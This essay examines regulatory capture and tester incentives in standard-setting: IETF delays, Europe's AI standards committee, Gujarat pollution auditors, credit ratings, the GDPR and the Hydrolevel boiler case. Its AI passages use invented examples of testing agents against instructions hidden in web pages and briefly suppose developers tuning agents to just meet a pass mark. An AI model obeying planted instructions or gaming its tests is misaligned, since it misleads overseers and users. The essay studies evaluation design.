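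The delay was also longer for applications and the layer just beneath them than for the older protocols lower down. New products were appearing in those upper layers, so one would expect companies to fight hardest there. Drafts with an author from a university or non-profit took about five months longer than others, again compared with non-binding documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade, since a company can give way on one standard in return for support on another. The evidence for this extra delay is weaker, because within single working groups it shrinks to three months and could be due to chance.

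These findings don't measure capture. A delay is evidence that members disagreed over something valuable, but it doesn't show who won or whether the public lost. Some delay is useful because the technology improves in the meantime. Earlier versions of the paper found that later documents cited the slower standards more often, but important standards may attract both more argument and more citations.

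Speed is a poor sign that a committee is free of capture, because a captured committee could also be fast. If every company on it wants the same lenient pass mark, they have no reason to argue over it. Simcoe also expects a quick result when one member has much better technology, more resources or stronger incentives than the rest.

### When waiting is worth it

In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe model delay in standards committees as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. The side with the better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it tends to hold out longer. The committee therefore tends to adopt the better proposal, but only after a delay.

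In an invented example, two companies each propose a test method for AI agents. Each would gain between 0 and 60 if the committee adopted its method, with every value equally likely and better methods worth more. Both pay for every week the argument lasts. The better method wins and is worth an average of 40 to its sponsor, but the two companies together spend an average of 20 on waiting, which leaves a net gain of 20. Choosing by coin toss on the first day would give an average net gain of 30, because neither company would spend anything on waiting.

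The companies would therefore have done better by tossing a coin. Users may prefer to wait, because they also benefit from a better method. If users gain exactly as much from a method as its sponsor does, waiting and tossing a coin are equally good, at 60 each. If users gain more than the sponsor, waiting is better, as long as they lose little while there is no standard.

Farrell and Simcoe also find that either procedure can be better. They add that a neutral outsider who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better. Reducing members' private gains from winning also shortens the wait for a decision, and it can give them a stronger incentive to improve their proposals beforehand. A committee could do this by requiring members to license their patents cheaply.

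### Choosing a body, and preparing the decision elsewhere

The IETF had few competitors, so its records can't show what companies do when they can choose between standards bodies. Chiao and colleagues compared the rules of nearly 60 bodies to test the forum-shopping model, using websites, official records, surveys and interviews. In this model, owners of strong technologies choose friendly bodies, while owners of weaker ones choose stricter bodies and concede more.

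The results mostly fit the theory. Bodies that leaned towards technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them. These bodies were also more common in mature fields, where the technologies on offer are probably stronger. As the theory also predicts, the link between leaning towards owners and demanding fewer concessions was much closer in fields with many bodies to choose from.

The same pattern appeared in the rules on patents. Bodies that require free licences were less likely to make members disclose their patents than bodies that allow "reasonable" fees. This makes sense, since a hidden patent does less damage if its owner can't charge for it.

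However, the study compares rules, not the decisions that committees made under them. In this data, an owner-friendly body that suits a mature field would look the same as one that companies have captured. It is also hard to tell from such a comparison whether the rules attracted certain companies or those companies shaped the rules.

Companies may also gain influence outside the official body. Aija Leiponen's *Competing through Cooperation* (2008) examined mobile telecoms, where companies belong to outside consortia and can compare positions there before the official meetings. According to Simcoe's summary, a company's place in this network of alliances was correlated with the success of its proposals at the official body. The success of proposals is a more direct measure of influence than delay. But companies with good engineers may well be invited to more consortia and also write better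 proposals. To call this capture, a regulator would still have to show that the successful proposals were worse for the public.

The EU's AI Act leaves little choice of standards body, because a standard carries a presumption of conformity only if the Commission has requested and cited it. The Commission gave the work to CEN and CENELEC and left out ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says the Commission reportedly thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI. It also asks whether the CEN and CENELEC committee is any better.

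### Who sits on Europe's AI committee

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The committee does not publish its membership list or minutes, and its secretariat did not answer a request for the list. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, and added others whom colleagues or conference programmes described as members. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

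The group admits that it could not confirm every name and that some members don't mention the committee online. It sees no reason to expect a bias, but there may be one. Consultants, for example, have a commercial reason to advertise their membership that civil servants lack.

The gaps make the committee's corporate share uncertain. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. With exactly 200 experts, the 78 people from companies and consultancies would make up 39% of the committee if none of the missing 57 belonged with them, and 68% if all of them did.

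The Commission accepted in that reply that industry had a majority, but called this normal for highly technical work and said that civil society was much better represented than in other areas of product safety. A year later, however, it told the Ombudsman that a task group within the committee had surveyed the members in March 2025 and found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

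Both descriptions could be true, depending on how consultants are counted. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with industry because they don't have to declare who pays them. Companies and consultants together made up 55% of its sample, and companies alone made up 38%. If many consultants described themselves as independent in the survey, that alone could have reversed the majority. Outsiders can't check this because the survey results are on an internal platform.

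The Commission can't answer the question either, because the membership list it can see shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. It is strange that the Commission lacks this information when it has to monitor the process, and collecting it would probably cost little.

### Whether the numbers matter

Experts draft the text in working groups, where they speak for themselves or their employers and decide by consensus. National standards bodies vote on the finished drafts, and each body forms its position in its own national committee. A company with offices in ten countries can join ten of these committees, while a small German firm will usually join one.

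Industry fills more than half the seats in the three national committees that Corporate Europe Observatory could examine, including 30 of the 52 in the Dutch committee. Civil society makes up 4% of the French committee and has two of the 89 members of the British one. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations to JTC 21. This doesn't give Microsoft three votes, because heads of delegation must present the position their national body has agreed, but they can choose what to emphasise and when to stay silent.

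The report also draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. One described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. A national official said that about twenty people in that country really follow the work and at most five write the text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often starts from an empty page, so companies with an existing internal policy can determine how the issues are framed. The interviews are useful because they describe how influence works, which a count of members can't show. But a campaign group chose whom to interview, several of the interviewees are anonymous, and outsiders can't check their accounts against the minutes.

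Other facts point away from industry control. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and consumer experts sit in every working group. The EU funds these organisations to take part in standard-setting of all kinds, with grants from about €366,000 a year for the trade unions to €1.65 million for the small-business group. But the organisations have no vote, and one expert from a non-profit said it had taken nine months to get access to the documents.

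The most informative episode is a dispute over quality management, because both the parties' positions and the outcome are known. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, already existed. A member of both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also the European committee's editor for the subject. The companies had an obvious interest in a standard that fitted their existing procedures.

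They also had a reasonable argument. Europe often adopts international standards, which make up 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's, and one set of rules is cheaper for everyone who sells in several markets. But the expert said the standard's definition of risk would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the AI Act required. The Commission also declined to rely on the standard.

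In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the companies' interest is clear and there is testimony that they acted on it, but the final rule did not shift in the way they wanted. This looks like a failed attempt at influence that caused a delay of more than a year. It failed partly because the committee and the Commission could compare the proposal with the text of the Act. A pass mark or a choice of attacks would be harder to challenge this way, since the Act contains no number to compare it with.

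### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, and to make consultants name their clients, as it does for its own expert groups. The Commission answered in February 2026 that its expert groups must not have conflicts of interest, and that applying the same rule to JTC 21 would exclude every AI company. It also said that releasing working papers would harm the business of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards.

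The first reply is convincing about membership, but it does not explain why the public shouldn't know whom the members work for. A committee can admit people with an interest and still make them declare it. The Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court has not decided whether the public must also have access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

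The inquiry closed on 25 November 2026 with the call for more openness mentioned earlier, but no finding of maladministration. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. This is some reassurance that a bad standard would meet resistance, but the decision is about the Commission's conduct and doesn't address whether companies dominate JTC 21.

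### Why the standards are late

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The original plan was probably never realistic, because it allowed less than two years and European standards take six on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

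The European delay may partly reflect the effect Simcoe found, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 fits that explanation, but there were other causes. No earlier harmonised standards had dealt with fundamental rights, and many of the drafts were not good enough. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, the European Commission found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. JTC 21 has no parallel track of non-binding documents to compare with its standards, so a researcher cannot separate these causes that way.

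The incentives also differ from those at the IETF, where a company that delays a standard usually delays its own product and so has a reason to settle. A company that would rather not have the AI Act's duties loses much less by waiting, and may gain. In Simcoe's model, members hold out longer when they lose less from delay. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies were deliberately slowing the work to keep it at the international level. No document proves this, and many smaller companies wanted the standards quickly because they need to know what the law requires of them.

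In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took the exceptional steps of giving the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee, and allowing a standard to be published after a positive first vote, without the usual second one. The group resembles the outsider who breaks deadlocks in Farrell and Simcoe's model, except that these experts were not outsiders. A small group is quicker but easier to influence, because a company needs to persuade fewer people. Using one may have changed less than it appears if only a handful of people were writing the text before. Dropping the second vote is probably the greater loss, because that vote gave national bodies another chance to stop a flawed draft.

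By October 2026, the committee had produced only one harmonised standard, on quality management. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The two postponed deadlines are December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the 2026 amendments are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

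### Does companies' own paperwork become the standard?

Late standards could give companies influence without any lobbying. If the Act's duties apply before the standards are ready, each company has to decide for itself what level of robustness is "appropriate". The maker of the screening agent would write its own test for instructions hidden in web pages, choose its own pass mark and record the result in its technical documentation. An inspector with no official test might well start from that documentation, which would make the company's approach the standard in practice.

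So far, companies have not gained the power to define their duties, because legislators moved the deadlines. The delay has instead given them more time without those duties. The argument will first be tested in December 2027 if the standards for robustness and cybersecurity are still missing.

Even then, the law would limit what a company gains. The company's own documents carry no presumption of conformity, so an authority could challenge a lenient pass mark more easily. For biometric systems, the rules are stricter when standards are missing, because providers can't assess themselves without harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. The argument is strongest for uses such as recruitment, where companies assess themselves in any case, and in countries whose authorities have too few technical staff to question companies' documents. The European Commission has said it could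 issue guidance to fill the gap left by missing standards, which those authorities could use.

General-purpose models already have a substitute for standards in the Code of Practice, which the Commission points to and independent chairs drafted. Model companies had their own workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory considers the process at least as friendly to industry as standard-setting. Civil society had a lesser role, but it could comment, and companies could not write the text alone. The European Parliament notes that following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

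The argument is more plausible if companies gain influence gradually. If Shrishak is right that whoever arrives with a finished policy sets the terms of discussion, every year of delay gives large companies time to write more policies, train staff in them and present them as established practice. A committee in a hurry would find those policies hard to refuse. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but researchers could do so by comparing the draft standards with companies' earlier documents if CEN and CENELEC released the drafts.

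A proposal the Commission made in October 2026 could also give privately written specifications a more direct route into law. It would cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times, it would also let companies rely on interim outputs to support conformity and allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under defined conditions. If those conditions don't cover who wrote a specification and who could object to it, a consortium of AI companies could write a test for its own products and have it count under EU law without taking it through JTC 21.

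## Experiments on who pays the tester, and on what new rules do to suppliers

Committee records show who took part in writing a standard, but rarely what would have happened if different people had taken part. The effect of who pays testers is easier to study, because a regulator can change the payment rules for some firms but not others. A regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat did this with pollution auditors, and the result is probably the best evidence on whether testers report differently when the tested firm picks and pays them. The effect of a new rule on companies that supply compliance tools is harder to study, since a law usually takes effect for everyone on the same day.

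### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in this trial chooses and pays a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards look strict on paper. Each audit team needs four qualified members and a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off anyone who files false reports.

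Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so at least some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reformed audit system. The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were required to have this kind of audit. A lottery assigned 233 of them to the reformed system for two years, and the other 240 carried on as before.

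Under the reformed system, a lottery also picked the auditor, and the plant had to accept the result. A central pool, funded with money the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor reported. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spot without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

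Late in the second year, the colleges made the same surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Plant picks and pays the auditor | Lottery picks, pool pays, colleges recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
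| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported more than a quarter of all readings as compliant. The reform removed about 80% of these false reports, but auditors in the reformed group still reported too many soot and dust readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it).

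Results can cluster just below a limit even when auditors report honestly. Plants might clean up only as much as the law demands, or a captured regulator might have set the limit where most plants could just meet it. In both cases the true readings would cluster there too, but they didn't. The auditors were writing down numbers that looked compliant without raising suspicion.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could check whether the reform had simply attracted more honest auditors by comparing each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant in the reformed group than at a plant that paid it directly, even though its certificates and staff were the same in both places. This is a bad sign for any scheme that relies mainly on accrediting good testers and then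 lets the tested company choose among them.

### Honest reports and cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group than at plants under the old system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants raise the old system's average, and capping their readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

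The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and often remained above the limit afterwards. This is probably because accurate reports changed what plants did where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

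Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They call these figures tentative because the estimate of pollution's cost to society rests on strong assumptions and the estimate of clean-up costs is incomplete.

### Which change did the work

The trial can't show what payment from a pool does by itself, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately and introduced them all as a package. The fee nearly doubled at the same time, although this didn't make auditors much richer. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, and the extra pay was 21,000.

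Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, while reports from the other plants hardly changed. The timing suggests that the bonus had an effect, but it was not randomly assigned, so something else could have changed at the same moment. The repeat measurements seem to have had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now suspected that checks could happen anywhere.

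Duflo and colleagues also argue convincingly that each part of the reform depends on the others. If a central pool pays auditors but the plant still chooses its own, auditors gain by being known as lenient. If auditors are assigned by lottery but nobody checks their work, they can pocket the fee and invent the readings, or take money from the plant on the side. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even an honest auditor has to skimp on the measurements.

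Repeat measurements at a rate of 20% will probably miss a single falsified reading, but an auditor who falsifies one reading at each of ten plants has only an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰), if the checks are independent. In Strausz's model of bribery, a certifier stays honest only if exposure is likely enough to threaten its future profits. Repeat measurements create that risk even if no customer notices a false certificate.

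The Gujarat experiment therefore gives little support to a reform that changes only who pays the tester. The evidence favours taking the choice of tester away from the tested firm, paying testers enough to do the work properly, and repeating some of the tests.

### Testers that compete for customers

In many parts of the US, car owners must get an emissions certificate and can choose which garage does the test. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 states that license several private firms as testers, 11 that run their own stations, one that does both and one that licenses a single private company. An inspector who wants to help a customer can retest a borderline car until it passes, test a cleaner car in its place or divert the exhaust from the sensor.

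Victor Bennett and colleagues studied New York's competing garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Where the state restricts the price of a test, leniency is one of the few ways garages can compete. Garages aren't located at random, so part of the difference could come from the cars in each area. But the loss of failed customers is what we would expect if drivers look for garages that will pass them.

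Outright fraud happens too. Automotive Fleet (2011) reported the arrest of four New York City inspectors accused of issuing more than 7,000 certificates to vehicles they had never tested. The case shows how little work a dishonest tester can do, but we can't tell from it how common such testers are.

Car owners have little reason to punish an emissions tester for wrongly passing their car, because most of the harm falls on other people, who breathe the exhaust and never see the certificate. Bond investors ought to be stricter with rating agencies, since they lose their own money when a rating is wrong.

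### Charging the company or charging the investor

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale that starts at AAA. Ratings carry legal weight, as AI certificates may one day, because some rules allow pension funds and insurers to hold only bonds above a certain grade. Rating agencies first charged investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds. One explanation is that cheap photocopying had let investors share ratings without paying (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*).

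Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1974, four years after Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used the gap as a natural experiment, with Moody's rating of the same bond as the benchmark. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. According to the published version, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, the rise occurred only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, meaning that S&P could expect higher fees or that the bond was riskier.

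The rise in ratings may reflect greater accuracy, although it looks like inflation. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after an agency began charging issuers, its default predictions became more accurate and timely compared with those of an agency that still charged investors. Becker and Milbourn mention as a possible reason that agencies consider a company's confidential information only if the company pays. This information could raise the ratings of sound companies that had looked doubtful from outside. It doesn't explain as easily why ratings rose only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, although inside information is probably also most useful for risky borrowers.

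When the tested company pays, the tester may therefore be both friendlier and better informed. More recent evidence points to friendliness. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Charging the users of a rating doesn't guarantee neutrality either. An investor who already owns a bond may want a high rating for it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which the investor's position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. A pool avoids the conflicts of interest in both arrangements, as long as the people who run it have no stake in the result.

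A theoretical paper, *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, argues that the use of ratings in regulation has probably distorted them more than the choice of who pays for them, which has received too much blame. A bank that needs a good rating to satisfy its supervisor may care little whether the rating is right.

### When a third agency arrived

Becker and Milbourn studied whether having more testers helps when tested companies choose their tester. They used the growth of Fitch, a third rating agency that expanded quickly from the late 1990s. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could check whether S&P and Moody's behaved differently where Fitch was stronger.

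Their ratings got worse by three measures. First, they moved closer to AAA. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, the shift was equivalent to a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. Comparing each company with itself over time lowers this to about one in nine, though that estimate is less certain. Second, ratings became less closely related to bond prices. Third, they predicted default less well. In one estimate, where competition was weak, companies with a low-grade rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a high-grade one, but only 2.2 times as likely where competition was strong.

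Becker and Milbourn found little sign that Fitch had grown in industries that were doing well anyway, or in ones where default was hard to predict. Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profits or borrowing, and accounting figures predicted default as well as before. Shopping around for the best rating can't easily explain the result either, because S&P and Moody's rated nearly all of these bonds whether or not the issuer paid. The most likely reason is that S&P and Moody's had less future profit to protect, as in Strausz's model.

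Other studies partly support this. HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023) describes a worldwide study in which the global agencies issued more inflated ratings after losing market power. Bae, Kang and Wang's *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question for the US with the same measure of competition, but the American studies together give no clear answer.

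Competition has also improved some ratings and forecasts. Becker and Milbourn cite a study which found that insurance ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that previously had only one agency. Another study found that competition improved equity analysts' forecasts of company results. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond rating may take ten or twenty years to test. Competition seems most dangerous where the tested company pays for the test and mistakes stay hidden for a long time.

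### What a privacy law did to the suppliers of websites

A new rule can also change the market for the tools that companies use to comply. Large suppliers could gain even without the cost advantage in Salop and Scheffman's model, because nervous customers may prefer a supplier they recognize.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018, offers a way to study how new rules affect suppliers. Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and show videos, and many of these vendors receive visitors' personal data. The GDPR made each of these vendors a legal risk, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue.

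For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times during 2018, starting just before the GDPR deadline. Their software visited each site as if from France and recorded which vendors it loaded. A week after the deadline, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down 15% from 14.5. Three-quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline.

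Sites mostly dropped smaller vendors. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each vendor's percentage market share and adding the results, so ten equal vendors score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. This index rose by 17% across all web vendors, from 146 to 171, and by 25% among advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. The overall score is low because it covers hundreds of vendors in different businesses.

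Google and Facebook account for the overall increase in the index, which would have fallen by 6% without them. Google's share of all the links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Both companies lost customers but gained share because their rivals lost more. Google Analytics, for instance, fell from 78% of sites to 72%.

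There is no sign here that Google or Facebook shaped the law for this purpose, so this would be concentration without capture. The screens that ask visitors for consent did not cause the increase, since concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without the usual consent software. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may have offered a better product or safer compliance. Yet keeping Google and Facebook meant extra work for sites in 2018, because neither company was part of the industry's common system for passing on consent choices.

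### How long it lasted, and where it didn't happen

By the end of 2018, the average site used about as many vendors as before, and overall concentration was only 0.6% above its starting point. In advertising, however, sites still used 6% fewer vendors, and the market was 6% more concentrated. Regulators had criticised advertising vendors most, but issued no fines to websites over such practices until the end of 2020. Sites may have become less cautious when they saw no fines.

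The long-run figures are less certain than those for the first week. The GDPR affected almost every large website, including many outside Europe, so Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group. Vendor use had already been growing by about 6% a year, which might explain some of the recovery. The researchers found the same pattern of fewer vendors and higher concentration around a revision of the industry's consent system in autumn 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in spring 2021, so it seems to return whenever sites expect enforcement.

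The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), has the same headline figures. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. They also found higher concentration, and most vendors lost market share.

Concentration did fall by nearly 5% in the first week among vendors of customer-service chat tools and of advertisements designed to look like ordinary content, though both markets were tiny. Johnson and colleagues also cite work by Zhuo and others, who found that the GDPR had no effect on how networks connect across the internet. This is consistent with the rise in concentration, because web vendors generate only a small part of internet traffic, so a change among them would hardly show up in data on network connections.

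The closest parallel to AI test software is the market for tools that help websites comply with privacy law. Use of these tools more than doubled by the end of 2018, and the market's concentration index rose by 56%, from 3,825 to 5,985. The two largest vendors' share rose from 83% to 92%. Very few sites used such tools at first, and the increase in concentration is probably exaggerated because the list of vendors predated the law and left out new entrants. TrustArc, the previous leader, won none of the few cases in which a site dropped either it or a rival, so a new rule may concentrate the market for compliance tools without favouring the company that led it beforehand.

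### How much of this applies to AI

An authority could copy much of the Gujarat system for a product like the screening agent in the earlier examples. Many companies could sell such agents, and many laboratories could learn to test them against hidden web instructions. The authority could assign laboratories by lottery, pay them from a fund and have another laboratory repeat some of the tests. It could also check whether scores cluster just inside the pass mark. Developers may train their agents to reach exactly that mark, so the authority could distinguish good engineering from false reports only by repeating tests.

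The most capable AI models are a harder case because so few companies develop them. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and no single one mattered much to an auditor once a lottery, rather than the plant, chose the auditor. With five developers and three qualified evaluators, a lottery would soon send each evaluator back to the same companies. A developer could still reward leniency with consulting work, early access to a new model or a job. The authority would also hesitate to punish an evaluator, because striking off one of three would remove a third of the capacity, compared with about 3% for one of 34 audit firms, assuming equal sizes.

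Evaluators may also need months to learn how a complicated system works. For markets with this problem, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning testers for longer than a year. Longer assignments save effort but give the tester and the company more time to become friendly. Duflo and colleagues add that, in theory, testers should care more about their reputations when there are few of them, but recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

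If the developer has kept the exact version and settings, a laboratory can repeat an AI test by running the same agent on the same pages, whereas nobody can resample last week's waste water. But the test must be large enough to distinguish an inaccurate result from chance. Suppose an evaluator reports that an agent obeys 2% of the instructions planted in the pages when the true figure is 6%. If the original test and the repeat each use 100 pages, a gap of four points could easily be chance. With 1,000 pages each, the gap would be more than four times the standard error, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

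Much AI testing is more like a search. An evaluator may spend weeks trying to make a model help with a cyberattack, then report that it found no way. If a second team succeeds, the first may have been lazy, dishonest or just unlucky, so an accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat would be hard to design. The authority could instead check whether the evaluator did the work it reported, by reading its logs or by planting a known weakness to see whether the evaluator finds it.

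The ratings studies add a reason to worry about rare and severe failures. If an agent often books the wrong flight, customers soon find out which evaluators missed the problem, and competition between evaluators might even help. But if a dangerous ability causes harm once in ten years, customers get almost no feedback about the evaluators, and those who compete for developers' business could be lenient for a long time before anyone noticed.

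Accurate tests also need consequences for bad results. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An AI company that can still sell a model after publishing a bad result has less reason to change the model.

An AI company that has to pass a test can't drop testing the way websites could drop most of their vendors. It can only choose which tool to buy, so the small market for privacy-compliance tools is a better guide to the effect on suppliers than web vendors as a whole. The GDPR results suggest measuring the market in the weeks around a deadline, such as December 2027 for the AI Act's high-risk uses, and again a year later. That would be harder than it was for the GDPR, because anyone can see which vendors a website loads, but companies keep their AI test records in private technical files. Researchers would need the authorities'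 help to count which tools companies use.

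## Four case histories: boiler valves, office documents, Java and Android

Experiments can measure how payment changes a tester's reports, but they can't show how a company uses a committee seat or a licence against a rival. Lawsuits sometimes reveal this, because courts can force companies to hand over letters and emails. Two of the four disputes below left that kind of record, and the other two took place largely in public.

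### One letter about boiler safety

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. A low-water fuel cutoff blocks the fuel before this happens. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the US market for these devices for decades with a design that used a floating bulb, which sinks as the water falls. In the mid-1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling one that used a fixed probe instead. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so the surface could briefly dip below the probe while the boiler still had enough water. Hydrolevel therefore added a short delay before the probe cut off the fuel.

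Blackmun (1982), writing for the US Supreme Court in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp*, recounts the boiler case. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit body, publishes a boiler code. The code was nominally voluntary, but 46 states and all but one Canadian province had adopted it. It required boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, which the operator uses to read the water level. The clause did not mention time delays.

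In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from M&M for several years, switched to Hydrolevel. John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that drafted and interpreted this part of the code. James and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurer. The conglomerate ITT controlled the insurer and bought M&M within the year. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer.

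Another M&M vice president signed the letter. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, as they did with all such questions, so he answered a question he had helped to write. He classed the reply as "unofficial", so the rest of the subcommittee did not have to see it. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it out on ASME stationery.

The reply stated that with a delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. That is true only if the probe is mounted too low. If the water falls 1 cm every ten seconds and the delay lasts 20 seconds, a probe mounted 3 cm above the lowest visible part of the glass still cuts the fuel with 1 cm to spare. The federal appeals court made the same point without the numbers. M&M's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

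M&M got what it wanted by controlling one answer about what the code meant, without changing the code itself. An AI test could be exploited in the same way. In the invented test for hidden web instructions, the committee had not decided whether an agent that drafts a forbidden email but doesn't send it has obeyed the instructions. Suppose one vendor's agent often drafts such emails but has a filter that reliably stops them from being sent. A competitor on the committee could badly damage this vendor with a single letter saying that drafting counts as obeying.

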